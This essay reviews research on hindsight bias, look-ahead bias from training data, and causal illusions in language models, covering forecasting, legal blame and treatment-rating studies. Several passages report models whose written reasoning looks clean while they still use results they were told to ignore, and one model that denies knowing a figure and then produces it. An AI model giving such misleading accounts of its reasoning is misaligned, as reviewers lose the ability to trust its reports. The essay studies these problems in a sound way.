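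The shift in probability is much harder to defend by appealing to moral luck. Someone who believes in moral luck can say that Frank deserves more blame than Su and that the two drives were equally dangerous. They have to say something like that, because the puzzle depends on the difference between the drivers being a matter of luck. *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* discusses hindsight bias as a rival explanation and connects it to luck. If the accident was likely all along, the driver was not so unlucky to have it. A juror who raises the probability after the fact is therefore treating an unlucky driver as a careless one, which moral luck does not justify.

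The law judges negligence by the risk at the time of the act. In experiments by Nobes and colleagues (2023), participants judged someone who acted accidentally to be more negligent when the outcome was worse, and this difference explained most of the extra blame. They usually gave high punishment only when there was both negligence and a bad outcome. If a judgment of negligence is mistaken, any blame based on it is mistaken too, even if outcomes can matter to blame in other ways.

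Hedden offers a better defence of the shift, arguing that an accident can be evidence about the risk. The flood story gives no odds, so a flood is some reason to guess that the risk was higher. In the neutral ending, the river was also low all season, which is a reason to guess that it was lower. But in the bad ending nobody saw the downpour coming, which counts against the idea that Ms. Russel should have foreseen it. Most people who saw both endings, and so had all the same clues, did not think that the two farms had faced different risks.

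If moral luck is accepted, GPT-4's side-by-side answers are defensible. It rated the two farmers' risk and negligence the same, but assigned more blame and punishment to the one whose workers died. Claude 2.1's answers are harder to justify, because it rated the objective risk nearly the same for both farmers but said that one of them should have been much more aware of it. Moral luck also can't excuse the higher probability estimates that GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 all gave when they saw only the ending with the flood.

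### Hindsight in twenty models from 2024

A much larger study suggests that these results extend beyond four models and one farm. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. They started from 200 situations in which a manager has to make a decision, such as whether to go ahead with the last phase of a drug trial, and made five tests of each bias for each situation, or 1,000 tests of hindsight bias per model. In each test, the model answers two nearly identical questions in separate conversations, and one of the questions contains an extra element meant to trigger the bias.

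Each test is scored from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. In most tests, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. For example, estimates of 60% and 40% would give (60 − 40) / 60 = 0.33, which is also the average hindsight bias score across the 20 models. A program that picked answers at random scored 0.01.

All 20 models had positive scores, ranging from 0.12 for the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The small Llama's score is weak evidence of low bias, because the model failed to choose an answer in a third of the survey's tests. GPT-4o scored 0.34 and Claude 3 Haiku 0.47. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.17, much better than Flash, but the researchers found no clear relation between a model's overall level of bias and its size or general ability.

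Unlike Almeida's models, these could reason freely in writing before they chose an answer. Forcing models to reply with just a number therefore probably does not fully explain the bias in the flood experiment. The survey is weaker evidence about negligence, because its situations come from management and its scores combine large shifts in some tests with none in others. It is also dated, since few of its 20 models had the long training in reasoning that is now standard, and developers have replaced most of them.

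### Do newer models do better?

Nobody seems to have repeated the flood experiments on models released in 2025 or 2026. The newer evidence on legal judgment is indirect because it comes from experiments that vary something else a judge should ignore.

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, varied the order of the evidence in six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case had one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the likelihood of guilt from 1 to 10. The order of the passages should make no difference, but it clearly affected GPT-4o's ratings and had a similar but smaller effect on GPT-5.2's. Prompts that stressed legal expertise or careful deliberation, or asked for an explicit justification, did not reliably help either model.

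In Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), the irrelevant factor was sympathy for the defendant. GPT-4o decided a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. In some versions the defendant was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation after the war, and in others he showed no remorse and mocked the court. The versions also differed in whether precedent favoured upholding the conviction. Sympathy had swayed the human judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent. Tests on many other models gave largely similar results.

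GPT-4o resisted the influence of a sympathetic defendant but was swayed by the order of the evidence. A model's resistance to one irrelevant fact therefore appears to be a poor guide to its resistance to another, and neither study can replace a test with an accident. The smaller order effect in GPT-5.2 makes it plausible that hindsight bias has shrunk too, but this is only one comparison between two models from the same company, and it measures a different bias.

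Better reasoning helped with the bets whose odds a model could work out, but the evidence is less encouraging for less clear-cut judgments. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with non-reasoning versions, using 30 short stories that test six biases, though not hindsight bias. The reasoning models were no less biased overall, and allowing them more reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. Nunes and colleagues likewise found that most reasoning models applied rules in the same way regardless of reasoning effort.

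In one experiment, reasoning even seemed to make models more susceptible to an irrelevant influence. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers pushed models towards anger and then asked them to rate blame and punishment in legal cases. With reasoning switched on, the anger tended to raise both ratings, as it does in people. With reasoning off, the effect was weaker in some models and vanished or reversed in others. This may matter for accident cases because, in the bad ending of the flood story, two children die slowly in a trapped house. That detail could make a reader, or a model trained on what readers write, judge more harshly without changing their view of the risk.

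Kneer and Skoczeń put their stories and data online, so a repeat on current models would need new material, as with the published bets. Nunes and colleagues had the same problem with their rule-breaking cases, so they wrote matching ones that no model could have seen. For example, they replaced a guide dog in a restaurant with another disabled customer's service dog. The four models they tested judged the new cases much as people did. Both people and models also gave the exact wording of the rule slightly less weight in the new cases than in the old. Nobody had predicted this difference, and the models could not have copied it from published results.

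## Forecasting past events while told to ignore the result

Kneer and Skoczeń invented the flood on the strawberry farm, so a model could get the outcome only from the prompt. The outcome of a real event may already be in the model's training text. For example, a bank's auditors might use a model to judge whether the bank should have foreseen a large customer's default in 2023. Even if they leave the default out of the question, a model whose training text runs to 2025 may have been trained on reports of it. The obvious precaution is to tell the model to use only what people knew at the time. Researchers call this simulated ignorance, as opposed to the true ignorance of a model whose training text ends before the event.

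### An instruction to forget everything after 2022

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models told to ignore what they know about a result forecast as they would if they didn't know it. They used about 470 yes-or-no questions with known answers from tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus, on subjects from elections to company results. About 200 of the questions resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff, and the rest after the models' cutoffs. Nine models, eight of them released in 2025, gave a probability for each question. In one version of the prompt, the researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, a date before any of the questions resolved.

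They scored the forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance of a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025 at 45%. The ceasefire happened, so the forecast scored (0.45 − 1)² = 0.30. A forecast of 90% would have scored 0.01.

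Without the instruction to ignore the result, the models did much better on the earlier questions, whose answers they could have read, than on the later ones. The instruction closed only 48% of this gap, and every model still did significantly better on the earlier questions.

The instruction worked far better on some subjects than on others. It closed 91% of the gap in business, leaving a difference of only 0.010 in Brier score, but 33% in politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder for models to suppress. They didn't measure how much coverage each event received, so this is only a plausible guess.

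### Were the later questions harder?

The models might also have done worse on the later questions because those questions were harder. To check, the researchers looked at the forecasts people made on Metaculus in the first two weeks of each question. These scored almost the same on the earlier questions (0.232) as on the later ones (0.243), while the models' average went from 0.11 to 0.24.

This check doesn't account for how far ahead the models had to forecast. People forecast from the day a question opened, but the instruction told every model to forecast from January 2023. An event in mid-2023 is much closer to that date than one in 2025, so even a model that followed the instruction perfectly might do better on the earlier questions.

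A second check avoids this problem by giving two models the same questions, from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training text runs to about the end of that year, while GPT-5.1's stops in September. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions about events after both cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21, so it isn't the better forecaster in general. Each model's scores also worsened abruptly at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek.

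Part of DeepSeek's advantage may have come from reading about the weeks before each event rather than about the result. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates the two sources because recent background is legitimate knowledge in a test of a model's forecasting skill. The instruction still failed, however, because it told DeepSeek to use neither.

### Consequences that give the result away

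Ignoring the result is difficult partly because an event can affect facts that seem unrelated to it. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of the Tokyo Olympics. A model told to assume a 2018 knowledge cutoff should expect the Games in 2020, as planned. To answer correctly, it has to ignore the COVID-19 pandemic, which delayed them to 2021, even though the pandemic isn't in the question.

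Three models from 2024, since replaced, changed their answers as instructed on about 82.5% of questions that asked directly about a later fact. On indirect questions, like the Olympics one, they did so only 19.2% of the time. Two reasoning models from early 2025 did so more often on the indirect questions, roughly 50% of the time for OpenAI's o3 and 70% for DeepSeek-R1.

Better prompts help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate the date limit and recall a relevant dated fact before answering. On a stricter version of the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the events it was supposed to leave out. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, the new prompt raised the rate from 61.6% to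 70.2%, and step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference. Even the highest of these rates means failure on about 30% of questions, which is a problem for anyone who needs to rely on a single answer.

### Reasoning that looks clean

Written reasoning might at least let a reviewer see when a model has used knowledge it was told to ignore. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the models' reasoning for contradictions and for references to anything after the permitted date. Human annotators who checked 36 examples agreed with GPT-4o 94% of the time.

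| Measure, with the instruction in place | Three reasoning models | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining gap in Brier score, direct answers | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Remaining gap in Brier score, with written reasoning | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Reasoning without contradictions | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| Reasoning without references to later events | 98.8% | 98.2% |

The models trained to reason kept more of their unfair advantage, although their reasoning contained very slightly fewer forbidden references. More importantly, a reviewer checking for such references would have approved more than 98% of the answers in each group, yet both groups still forecast better than they should have been able to.

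It is hard to tell from a forecast's text whether the model used its knowledge of the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. It wrote that history suggested a rough starting point of 10–20%, then answered 4%. There was no ceasefire. The model may have remembered that, or it may have lowered the figure because neither side seemed ready to stop, as a careful person might have done in January 2023. Its reasoning doesn't show which. The effect of remembered results is visible only in the average over many questions, so a reviewer can't detect it from one case.

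Li and colleagues propose that training rewards reasoning models both for correct answers and for reasoning that appears to follow instructions, so the models learn to build an acceptable argument for an answer they already have. They did not test this. A simpler possibility is that the three reasoning models have later cutoffs on average than the other six, and so were trained on more text about the events of 2023. Either explanation is compatible with the reasoning models' better results on the Olympics-style questions, because a model can work out the expected year from the Games' four-year cycle. There is no such rule for working out how confident an honest forecaster would have been about a ceasefire.

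Asking the model whether it knows the result isn't a safe alternative. In an example from *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), GPT-5 denied knowing a past financial figure and then produced the correct value.

### When a date is enough

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, measured how much a bare date changes a model's judgment. The test uses American economic statistics for 258 months from 2005 to 2026, each month's set containing only what was public at the time. The model reads one month's statistics and writes eight hypotheses about the market, each with a predicted direction. Jia varied what the model could learn about the date:

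- The full version gives the date and other details that identify the period.
- The date-only version gives the date but removes those details.
- The masked version removes both.
- The wrong-date version labels the statistics with a date 66 months away from the true one.

Jia then compared the share of pessimistic predictions in 11 crisis months, such as those after September 2008, with the share in 36 months from calm years. To measure the effect of the date, Jia took the difference between crisis and calm months in the date-only version and subtracted the same difference in the masked version. The effect was 32.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 21.5 for GPT-5.5. The statistics were the same in both versions, so the extra pessimism must come from what the models associate with the dates.

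Newer models do worse here. All six models from 2026 showed the effect, as did four of the five from 2025, but none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it did. The older models still had some memory of the period. Llama 3.1 70B could often recall which way the market had moved in a given month, but seeing the date did not make its predictions more pessimistic. Jia could not establish what had changed; the newer models differ both in their training methods and in how recent their training text is.

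In the wrong-date version, the models' pessimism tracked the false date rather than the true one. When Jia sorted the same predictions by the false dates instead of the true ones, the difference between crisis and calm months was 45.0 points larger for Sonnet 5 and 16.1 points larger for GPT-5.5. The models therefore readily accept a date that contradicts the data they are given, even though they struggle to obey an instruction to forget.

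Some of the pessimism may be legitimate. Investors in October 2008 knew that the bank Lehman Brothers had failed, though the monthly statistics published by then barely reflected it. A date can lead the model to recall what people knew that month as well as what they learned later, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Jia describes the leak as knowledge of the period, which need not include the exact result.

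Removing the date doesn't reliably hide the period either. GPT-5.5 identified the correct year from the masked statistics for every month before its cutoff, Sonnet 5 for 95% of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for only 20%. Yet showing the date shifted Haiku 4.5's predictions even more than Sonnet 5's.

The results come mainly from one task, although Jia found the same effect of the date in all three models tried in a smaller test on government bond yields. The results can also depend on technical settings. When Jia ran one Qwen model at a different numerical precision, the effect fell from 19.3 points to 5.6, no longer distinguishable from zero.

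### Memorised results in financial forecasts

Researchers in finance call this problem look-ahead bias. They often evaluate a trading method with a backtest, which applies the method to old data and calculates what it would have earned. A backtest is misleading if the method uses information that nobody had at the time. Jia cites an audit of five trading systems built on language models. The systems' returns relative to risk fell by 51–62% once the test period passed the models' cutoffs.

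Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a statistical test for memorised results. They first give the model only a company's name and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before a model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the researchers add two of these together:

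Recall score = P(up) + P(down)

A score near 1 means the model is highly confident about the direction, and a score near 0 means it would answer "unknown". The tested model, Llama 3.3 70B, dates from late 2024 and has a cutoff of December 2023. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, it gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. On 28 July, Kodak had announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day.

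In the second step, the model reads a news headline and classifies it as good, neutral or bad for the share price (+1, 0 or −1). The researchers then check whether these classifications predict the next day's return better when the recall score is high. Using 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, they estimated:

Extra return per step of the headline rating = 0.141% + 0.162% × recall score

A good headline was therefore associated with a return 0.141% higher than a neutral one with no recall, and 0.303% higher with full recall. The effect was smaller in a similar test on forecasts of company investment, where a one-standard-deviation rise in the recall score strengthened the link between forecast and result by about 12%, compared with 32% for share returns.

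The larger effect may instead arise because news about heavily reported companies moves prices more, and the model remembers those companies best. The researchers answer that the link with recall disappeared in 2024, after the cutoff. But recall scores were practically zero for every company that year, so the regression had almost no variation with which to detect one. The date-only question provides better evidence. Although the model was shown no news, the direction it recalled predicted returns on days when its recall score was above the median and had no detectable relation to them on other days.

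The model also had some real skill, since its headline ratings still predicted 2024 returns, which it could not have memorised. In older data, skill is hard to distinguish from memorisation because both produce the same forecast. A model that has memorised Kodak's rise can also readily produce a causal explanation for it.

### Training on text up to a date

In the Kodak case, the model probably learned the event and its result together, from the announcement of the loan and later articles about the share price surge. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* adds that much training text may be undated, which would make it hard for a model to separate what people wrote before an event from what they wrote after it.

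Later writing can also exaggerate how clear the signs were. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can spot bias in news articles, lists typical indicators of hindsight bias, including claiming that a result was inevitable and quoting early warnings while omitting the uncertainty of the time. A model trained on such articles could learn their account of what was foreseeable even if it never stated the result.

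The cleanest solution is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve small models trained this way, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each using about 2,000 hours of processor time. Developers must also filter the examples that teach a model to follow instructions, since these can mention later events. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a model limited to text up to 1999 in both stages of training, and acknowledges that such limits reduce performance.

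Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, built larger versions with 4 billion parameters and argue that the loss is now very small, but their own results suggest a larger one. The 2024 version averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and language, against 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary model of about the same size. On the harder of two sets of science questions, it scored 35.1% against Gemma's 54.9%. The leading models are also much more capable than Gemma 3 4B.

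The more serious limitation for somebody reviewing a decision is that these models can process only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time, which is far too few for the file on a failed merger or a medical case. The limit is high enough for a news story, and share portfolios based on the models' analysis of news performed nearly as well as those based on analysis by unrestricted models.

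Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, doubt that anyone could afford to train a leading model just for backtests. Much of the text that such models need is also recent, so there might not be enough older text. They propose steering an existing model with two small ones, one trained on the material to forget and the other on the material to keep. Before each word, every model gives each candidate word a score, and the method adjusts the large model's score:

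New score = large model's score + α × (score from the "keep" model − score from the "forget" model)

The number α sets the strength of the correction. If the "forget" model gives a high probability to the name of a company that a firm later bought, and the "keep" model doesn't, the name becomes less likely to appear in the answer. The method significantly reduced Gemma 3 27B's recall of past mergers, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. It can fail when the small models use a different answer format from the large one. Removing knowledge of a list of mergers is also much easier than removing knowledge of everything that followed from them.

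### Leaked knowledge and hindsight bias

Leaked knowledge and hindsight bias are different problems, although the first can cause the second. Suppose that a well-informed manager would have put the chance of a supplier's collapse at 20%, and the supplier then collapsed. A model that remembers the collapse might give a forecast of 90%. In a forecasting test, the leak improves the model's Brier score from 0.64 to 0.01 and makes it look skilful. As an estimate of how likely the collapse seemed beforehand, the same 90% shows hindsight bias, because it is 70 points too high and makes the manager look careless.

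A leak from training data and hindsight bias can each occur without the other. A model in a backtest can profit from a remembered price without judging what anyone could have foreseen. The models that read about the strawberry farm overrated the risk of a flood after reading in the prompt that one had happened, with no leak from training. Li and colleagues measured the leak, but their results can't show how large the hindsight bias was on any one question, because nobody knows what the right probability was.

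Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested hindsight bias more directly on models from late 2026, using 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. Models estimated the probability of a consequence without being told what had happened. In separate conversations, they were told that it had happened and estimated how likely it had seemed from the situation alone. Some of these conversations included an instruction to set the result aside.

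When told to ignore the result, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave slightly lower probabilities than they had without knowing it. They overcorrected, whereas a similar instruction did little to reduce the bias in Fischhoff's students. Leaving out the instruction raised Sonnet 5.5's estimates by an average of 3.93 points, to at most about two points above those it gave without knowing the result.

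This is encouraging for cases where a model learns the result from the prompt, but ignoring the result is easier for everyday situations than for accidents or wars. The model can reread a short description and judge it again without the result, but it can't do that for an event covered in thousands of its training articles, where the background and the result appeared together.

A reviewer who asks what a decision-maker could have known should therefore first check whether the model could have read about the case. If the case is unpublished or falls after the model's cutoff, the model can learn the result only from the prompt or the file, and an instruction to ignore the result may help. The file also needs checking, because *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) warns that a record of a clinical trial's "design" can contain entries made after the trial ended. The public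 register of trials keeps every earlier version of a record, so a researcher can see what it contained at the start. A reviewer needs a similarly dated copy of the case file.

If a case could have been in the training data, the model's estimate of how things looked beforehand is a judgment made in hindsight, whatever date the prompt specifies. The estimate will tend to be too harsh on people whose decisions turned out badly and too generous to those whose decisions turned out well. Leaving the result out of the prompt doesn't solve this. A question like the one about Kodak, which gives only a name and a date, can show that the model has information about the result, but a reply of "unknown" doesn't prove that it has none. The model can still help by finding documents from before the decision, because the reviewer can check the date on each one but has no such check for a probability.

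## Treatments that make no difference to recovery

The family who credited a herbal tea with a man's recovery had only one case as evidence. Records of many patients would have let them compare those who drank the tea with those who didn't. Psychologists use records like these in the contingency judgment task, the standard laboratory test for causal illusions.

Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, ran a typical version of this experiment with 150 students, who imagined they were specialists in a dangerous disease called Lindsay Syndrome. For one patient at a time, the students saw whether the patient had taken an experimental drug called Batatrim, predicted whether the patient would recover, and then learned what had happened. Afterwards they rated the drug from 0 (not effective at all) to 100 (totally effective).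 The correct rating was 0, because 75% of the patients who took the drug recovered, and so did 75% of those who didn't.

The usual measure is the recovery rate with the treatment minus the rate without it:

ΔP = P(recovery | treatment) − P(recovery | no treatment)

Suppose that a hospital has records of 100 patients.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 treated patients | 32 | 48 | 40% |
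| 20 untreated patients | 8 | 12 | 40% |

ΔP = 32/80 − 8/20 = 0.40 − 0.40 = 0

Treated patients account for 80% of all recoveries, but they also account for 80% of all patients, so a useless treatment would produce the same share. The 32 recoveries still look impressive because they outnumber the recoveries without treatment by four to one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 32 of the 80 treated patients would have recovered anyway.

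People are usually good at detecting real effects, but they tend to see a benefit even when recovery is just as likely without the treatment (ΔP = 0), according to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*. The review *Illusions of causality* reports that this illusion is stronger when recovery is common (75%, for example) than when it is rare (25%). *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* reports that it also grows with the share of patients who take the treatment. Both conditions increase the number of people who take the treatment and get better. More data may not help, since students who saw 288 patients rated the treatment Batatrim about as highly as those who saw 48.

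### The same task for language models

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the task. Newer models have since replaced all three. The study used 1,000 generated sets of records, each listing 20 to 100 patients and designed to have a ΔP of zero. The treatments were invented drugs, unnamed ones ("medicine A"), alternative medicine such as acupuncture, and established drugs such as paracetamol.

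In most prompts, the model had to imagine being a doctor at a hospital where the drug could "potentially" resolve the patients' crisis immediately, but nobody had thoroughly validated it. The model then had to rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 (non-effective) through 50 ("quite effective") to 100 (totally effective), replying with only a number.

| Model | Average rating | Standard deviation | Median | Ratings of 0 |
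|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.2 | 12.5 | 75 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5 | 16.8 | 50 | 12.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.8 | 23.9 | 50 | 28.5% |

GPT-4o mini never rejected a treatment in 1,000 attempts. Gemini had the lowest average, but its answers were widely split. It gave 0 more than a quarter of the time and 50 or more at least half the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues used the task again in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (October 2025). They ran each set of records ten times at a high temperature and got averages of 75.7, 40.5 and 33.1, similar to those from 2024. However, they used the same three models, and their averages at the default temperature are identical to the 2024 ones. The second study therefore supports the consistency of the first result but provides no evidence about newer models.

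Neither study tested people. The 2024 paper describes its results as similar to human results, while the 2025 paper says that differences in method rule out a fair comparison. The closest human figure comes from *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (Ng, Lee and Lovibond, 2023). Its participants watched a light and an electric shock that were unrelated, and on average rated the light's power to cause the shock at 56.8 out of 100. That is below GPT-4o mini's average and above those of the other two models. But the participants saw 32 events one after another and had to remember them, whereas the models were given the whole list at once, which should have made their task easier.

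### Is zero the only right answer?

With only 100 patients, equal recovery rates don't prove that a treatment does nothing. In the hospital example, the standard error of ΔP, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it, is:

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 80 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 0.122, or about 12 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from −24 to +24 points. The records are consistent with a useful drug or an equally harmful one, so uncertainty alone is no reason to think benefit is more likely than harm.

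A prior belief could be such a reason. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) notes that what people believe beforehand will affect their conclusions when the sample is limited. Suppose that a doctor expects the drug to raise the recovery rate by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The doctor should combine that expectation with the observed difference of zero, dividing each by its variance (the square of its standard deviation or standard error, so 100 and 150):

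Updated estimate = (10/100 + 0/150) / (1/100 + 1/150) = 6 percentage points

So a reasonable doctor could still expect some benefit after seeing equal recovery rates. But six points is a modest effect, and it would hardly justify a rating of 75 on a scale where 50 means "quite effective".

The prompts may have encouraged the belief that medicines work, since they introduced the drug as a possible immediate cure. Ng and colleagues avoided this problem by using a light and a shock instead of a medical story. Their participants still saw a causal link, so the illusion in people doesn't depend on faith in medicine. Nobody ran a similar check on the three models. But Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that the models rated invented and unnamed treatments at least as highly as the others, so knowledge of particular drugs can't explain the ratings. A general assumption that medicines work could.

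For the established drugs, zero may be the wrong answer. A few dozen records with no difference shouldn't persuade a doctor that paracetamol fails to reduce fever. The prompts included an instruction to answer from the records, but no information about how the hospital had decided whom to treat. Equal recovery rates would suggest that a drug helped if doctors gave it mainly to the sickest patients, and that it did harm if they gave it mainly to the healthiest.

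An ideal judge could therefore justify rating some treatments slightly above zero, and familiar drugs higher. GPT-4o mini's average of 75 is still too high for treatments it knew nothing about. The case against Claude and Gemini is weaker, because many of their answers were at or near the middle of the scale.

### What the rating scale can hide

An unsure model might choose 50 because it is the middle number, as GPT-4 may have done in the flood experiment. On this scale, however, choosing 50 means rating the drug "quite effective". The students who rated Batatrim used a scale with labels only at its two ends.

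The scale also has no ratings for harm, so any error or doubt can only raise a rating. Ng and colleagues measured this effect by giving a second group a scale from −100 (definitely prevents the shock) to 100 (definitely causes it). The average rating was 39.3, compared with 56.8 on the one-way scale, so about a third of the apparent illusion depended on the scale.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that the scale may not suit models well, and in 2024 they also tried a task without a scale. They asked the models to write headlines for research abstracts about absurd correlations, such as one between a first name and a company's share price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing as a journalist, claimed or hinted at a cause in 17.5% of its headlines. In an earlier study, 22% of press releases written by people did so. GPT-4o mini did so in 35.4% of its headlines, so it overstated causes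 in this task as well as on the scale.

The models had to reply with just a number, so they couldn't write out a calculation, and the researchers never asked them for the two recovery rates. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether the models miscounted the patients or counted them correctly but failed to compare the rates. People can make the second mistake. In another experiment by Ng and colleagues, participants learned both rates accurately and still believed in a causal link.

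The order of the records may have mattered too. The only list the 2025 paper prints in full starts with 13 patients who took the medicine and recovered, and ends with 13 who took it and did not. (Both recovery rates are about 80% in the paper's summary but 50% in the printed list. ΔP is zero either way because the two rates are equal.) The researchers suggest that early successes might raise the ratings, but they didn't test this.

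### Newer models and unequal groups

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used similar counts to test newer models in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. Nine models and 100 people read about the behaviour of two animal communities. The larger community had 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad, so 69% of acts were good in each. They then chose a teammate from one of the communities. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-5 and 12% for GPT-5.2. In a similar choice between two companies to invest in, people chose the smaller one 40% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 and 43% for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the average gap between models and people but didn't close it.

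Choosing the larger group isn't necessarily a sign of an illusion, because choosing either group loses nothing and the larger one has the longer record. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary good act and one imaginary bad act to each group's record, which puts the larger group slightly ahead, with 67.9% good acts to 66.7%.

Mai and colleagues also ran a version in which the larger community was slightly worse, with 16 good acts and 8 bad (67% good, compared with 69% for the smaller one). GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller community only 31% of the time. This is harder to defend, though the difference in rates is small. When the two groups had equally long records and clearly different rates, GPT-5.2 usually chose the better one. It can evidently use proportions, but group size also affects its choices.

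### Models that run the numbers

Current models can also write and run code, so they don't need to judge a list at a glance. In *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), models requested data from simulated systems and answered questions such as whether one variable affected another. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% right with at least one arrangement of tools and prompts. That score combines false alarms and missed effects, and separating them requires tests on data known to contain no effect.

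Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, made such data by shuffling every column of 11 real datasets, which destroys any relationship between the columns. GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, analysed each dataset 100 times to answer a research question, such as whether instructors' looks affect the ratings their students give them. It answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), and its average answers for the shuffled datasets ranged from 7 to 32, all on the "no" side.

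These answers are much better than GPT-4o mini's ratings of useless drugs, but the two setups differed. The agent was instructed to consider statistical significance, and 50 on its scale was a neutral midpoint, whereas 50 on GPT-4o mini's scale meant "quite effective". The agent also gave a strong yes in some runs. Rewolinski and colleagues traced these answers to the agent either misunderstanding statistical significance or trying several tests and relying on the one with the lowest p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect).

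The second mistake can occur even in a randomised experiment, where chance decides who gets the treatment. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models analyse simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each model could revise its analysis over ten rounds, seeing the estimated effect each time, and then chose which version to report. A correct 95% confidence interval would wrongly indicate an effect in 5% of such experiments. The models' first analyses, chosen before they saw any results, did so in 7.5%, and the ones they reported did so in 11.1%. Being able to keep searching therefore increased their false alarms by about half.

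False alarms were more common when models also decided how much evidence was enough. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight variables that might predict them. The task concerns prediction rather than causation, but models can make the same mistake of finding a relationship where none exists. In 110 samples, none of the variables was related to the returns, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported that it could beat a simple historical average in 34% of these samples, GPT-6.1 Sol in 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra in 44% and the older Qwen3-32B in 35%. A conventional statistical test gave a false alarm in 8%.

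Liu then added a sentence to the three commercial agents' instructions, telling them to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, taking into account everything they had tried. The table shows how often they claimed success with and without this rule. Liu ran Sol and Terra again without the rule for this comparison, so their figures differ slightly from those above.

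| Agent | No real signal, without the rule | No real signal, with the rule | Weak real signal, without the rule | Weak real signal, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The rule nearly eliminated false alarms, so these agents can withhold a finding when told what standard to apply. But with the rule, Sol and Terra also missed most of the real signals. Without it, the commercial agents were not clearly worse than the conventional test at telling signal from noise when Liu set the test to allow as many false alarms as the agents produced. Their main fault was accepting weak evidence. Qwen3-32B was worse than the test, because it claimed success almost as often without a signal as with one.

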